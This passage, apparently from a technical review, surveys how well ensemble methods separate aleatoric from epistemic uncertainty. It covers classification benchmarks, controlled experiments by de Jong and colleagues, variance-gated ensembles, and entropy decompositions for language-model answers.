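Researchers have run several such tests in classification. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty interact. The paper calls this unexpected because only epistemic uncertainty should depend on the model.

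In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh published a larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which compared nineteen methods. Twelve of them give a distribution over possible predictions, so the entropy rule can be applied to them. The rank correlation between the average member entropy and the mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that no existing approach separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

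The researchers measured the true noise as the entropy of the labels that several people had given each picture in a version of ImageNet. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy, even with the best way of turning each method's output into a single score.

Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable part at 0.45 or less. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training data. The distance was the best at detecting corrupted pictures, but the researchers had tuned it on corruption of the same severity, and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity.

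De Jong and colleagues object that correlated estimates do not prove failure, because good estimates must correlate if the true uncertainties do. For example, among inputs with equally many training outcomes, the two estimates of the learner that copies frequencies are perfectly correlated, and both are right. The limit of 0.45 may also be too low, since it comes from comparing imprecise human labels with an imprecise model estimate, and errors in either usually weaken a correlation. Correlations above 0.78 are suspicious, but a controlled experiment is better evidence.

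They ran two such experiments. In one, they trained classifiers on seven amounts of data, from 1 to 100 per cent of the training set. In the other, they randomly changed a share of the labels, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true uncertainty and correlated both estimates with it. The table shows the results for ensembles with the entropy rule.

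| Estimate and what varied | Ideal | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | ImageNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information, amount of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information, label noise | 0 | 0.31 | above 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy, amount of data | 0 | −0.90 | above 0.9 | 0.95 |

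The last two ImageNet values are given as absolute values, so their signs are unknown. The last two fine-tuned values are 0.985 and 0.904, both far from zero, though the paper's text and table differ on which is which.

On ImageNet, mutual information passes both tests, while the average entropy also responds to the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the networks that De Jong and colleagues trained from scratch had lower entropy when they had less data, the opposite of what Wimmer and colleagues found on the same images. This is probably because De Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller datasets, which can make networks overconfident. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the average entropy, depending on how the models are trained.

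The fine-tuned ensemble is the most relevant to large generators, because ensembles of these models often share pretrained weights. Its three members all started from the same network, and their mutual information was very small throughout. The estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were almost completely mixed. However, pretraining can't explain all of the earlier benchmark's results, because de Jong and colleagues report that its CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch.

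These correlations ignore the size of a change, so an entropy term that rises only from 0.500 to 0.506 as data becomes scarce can still have a correlation near 1 with the error. They also use averages over a test set, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success at that level doesn't guarantee that the split is right for individual inputs.

### Small ensembles

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) cites evidence that the additive split breaks down when an ensemble has few members. The split is exact for those members, but they may poorly represent the other models that training could have produced. The number of members should therefore stay the same throughout a test.

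One remedy is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of different members, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the ensemble size. With kernels, the average squared distance over the same pairs is 2(W − B), so the unbiased variance estimator already includes this correction.

Gillis and colleagues propose a cheaper method for classifiers. For each class, it computes a gate

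Γ = 1 − exp(−p̄ / (ks))

where p̄ is the average probability that the members give the class, s is the standard deviation of those probabilities, and k is an adjustable constant. The method multiplies each member's probabilities by the gates and rescales them to sum to 1. With k = 1 and an average probability of 0.5, the gate is almost 1 if s is 0.05 but only 0.71 if s is 0.4, so classes on which the members disagree lose weight. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of members.

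A related score for deciding whether to trust a prediction combines the gap between the two most likely classes with the disagreement among ensemble members. Because the score merges confidence and disagreement, success at flagging errors would not show that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Recent tests on language models

Tests on generative models from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine one kind of uncertainty at a time. Some use tasks with a known distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) contains 448 tasks in which a language model must draw independent samples from a distribution that the prompt states directly, defines in code or describes in a word problem. Results varied widely, and several models that were strong overall scored 0 per cent on shuffling tasks. A model may therefore fail to reproduce a distribution even when the prompt fully specifies it, and its kernel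 entropy is then an unreliable estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) also evaluates models on tasks where the true uncertainty is known exactly. Running an ensemble on such tasks could test both the epistemic and the aleatoric terms.

Other tests vary the question. Questions with several valid answers and ambiguous questions both have high aleatoric uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues found that all the methods they tested gave higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers. But ambiguous questions had lower scores than wrongly answered ones, because the models tended to pick one interpretation and answer confidently, so the scores don't reliably reflect the uncertainty of ambiguous questions.

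*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second language model to read several answers to a question and label whether they differ because the question is unclear, because knowledge is missing, or both. To test the labels, the researchers clarified the questions labelled ambiguous, and the uncertainty fell greatly. The test is most convincing if, as a control, clarifying the questions labelled as lacking knowledge makes little difference but supplying the missing fact reduces the uncertainty.

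If somebody can list every correct answer to a question, the entropy of a model's answers splits exactly. Write c for the probability of a correct answer and h(c) for the entropy of whether the answer is correct. Then

total entropy = h(c) + c × (entropy among correct answers) + (1 − c) × (entropy among wrong answers)

Suppose a model is asked for a desert animal and answers "camel" 40 per cent of the time, "scorpion" 40 per cent and "penguin" 20 per cent. The total is 1.52 bits, of which 0.80 comes from variety among correct answers and 0.72 from the possibility of error. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) uses a similar formula for models that answer questions about images, but replaces h(c) with −c log c and drops the last term. This leaves out the contribution of the wrong answers and gives 1.06 bits here. This version also assigns no epistemic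 uncertainty to a model that is always wrong, however much its wrong answers vary.

Researchers could use the full formula and an ensemble to check whether the variance term tracks the part due to errors and the entropy term tracks the variety among correct answers. They would also have to look for ensemble members that each always give a different correct answer, since those members disagree without making errors.
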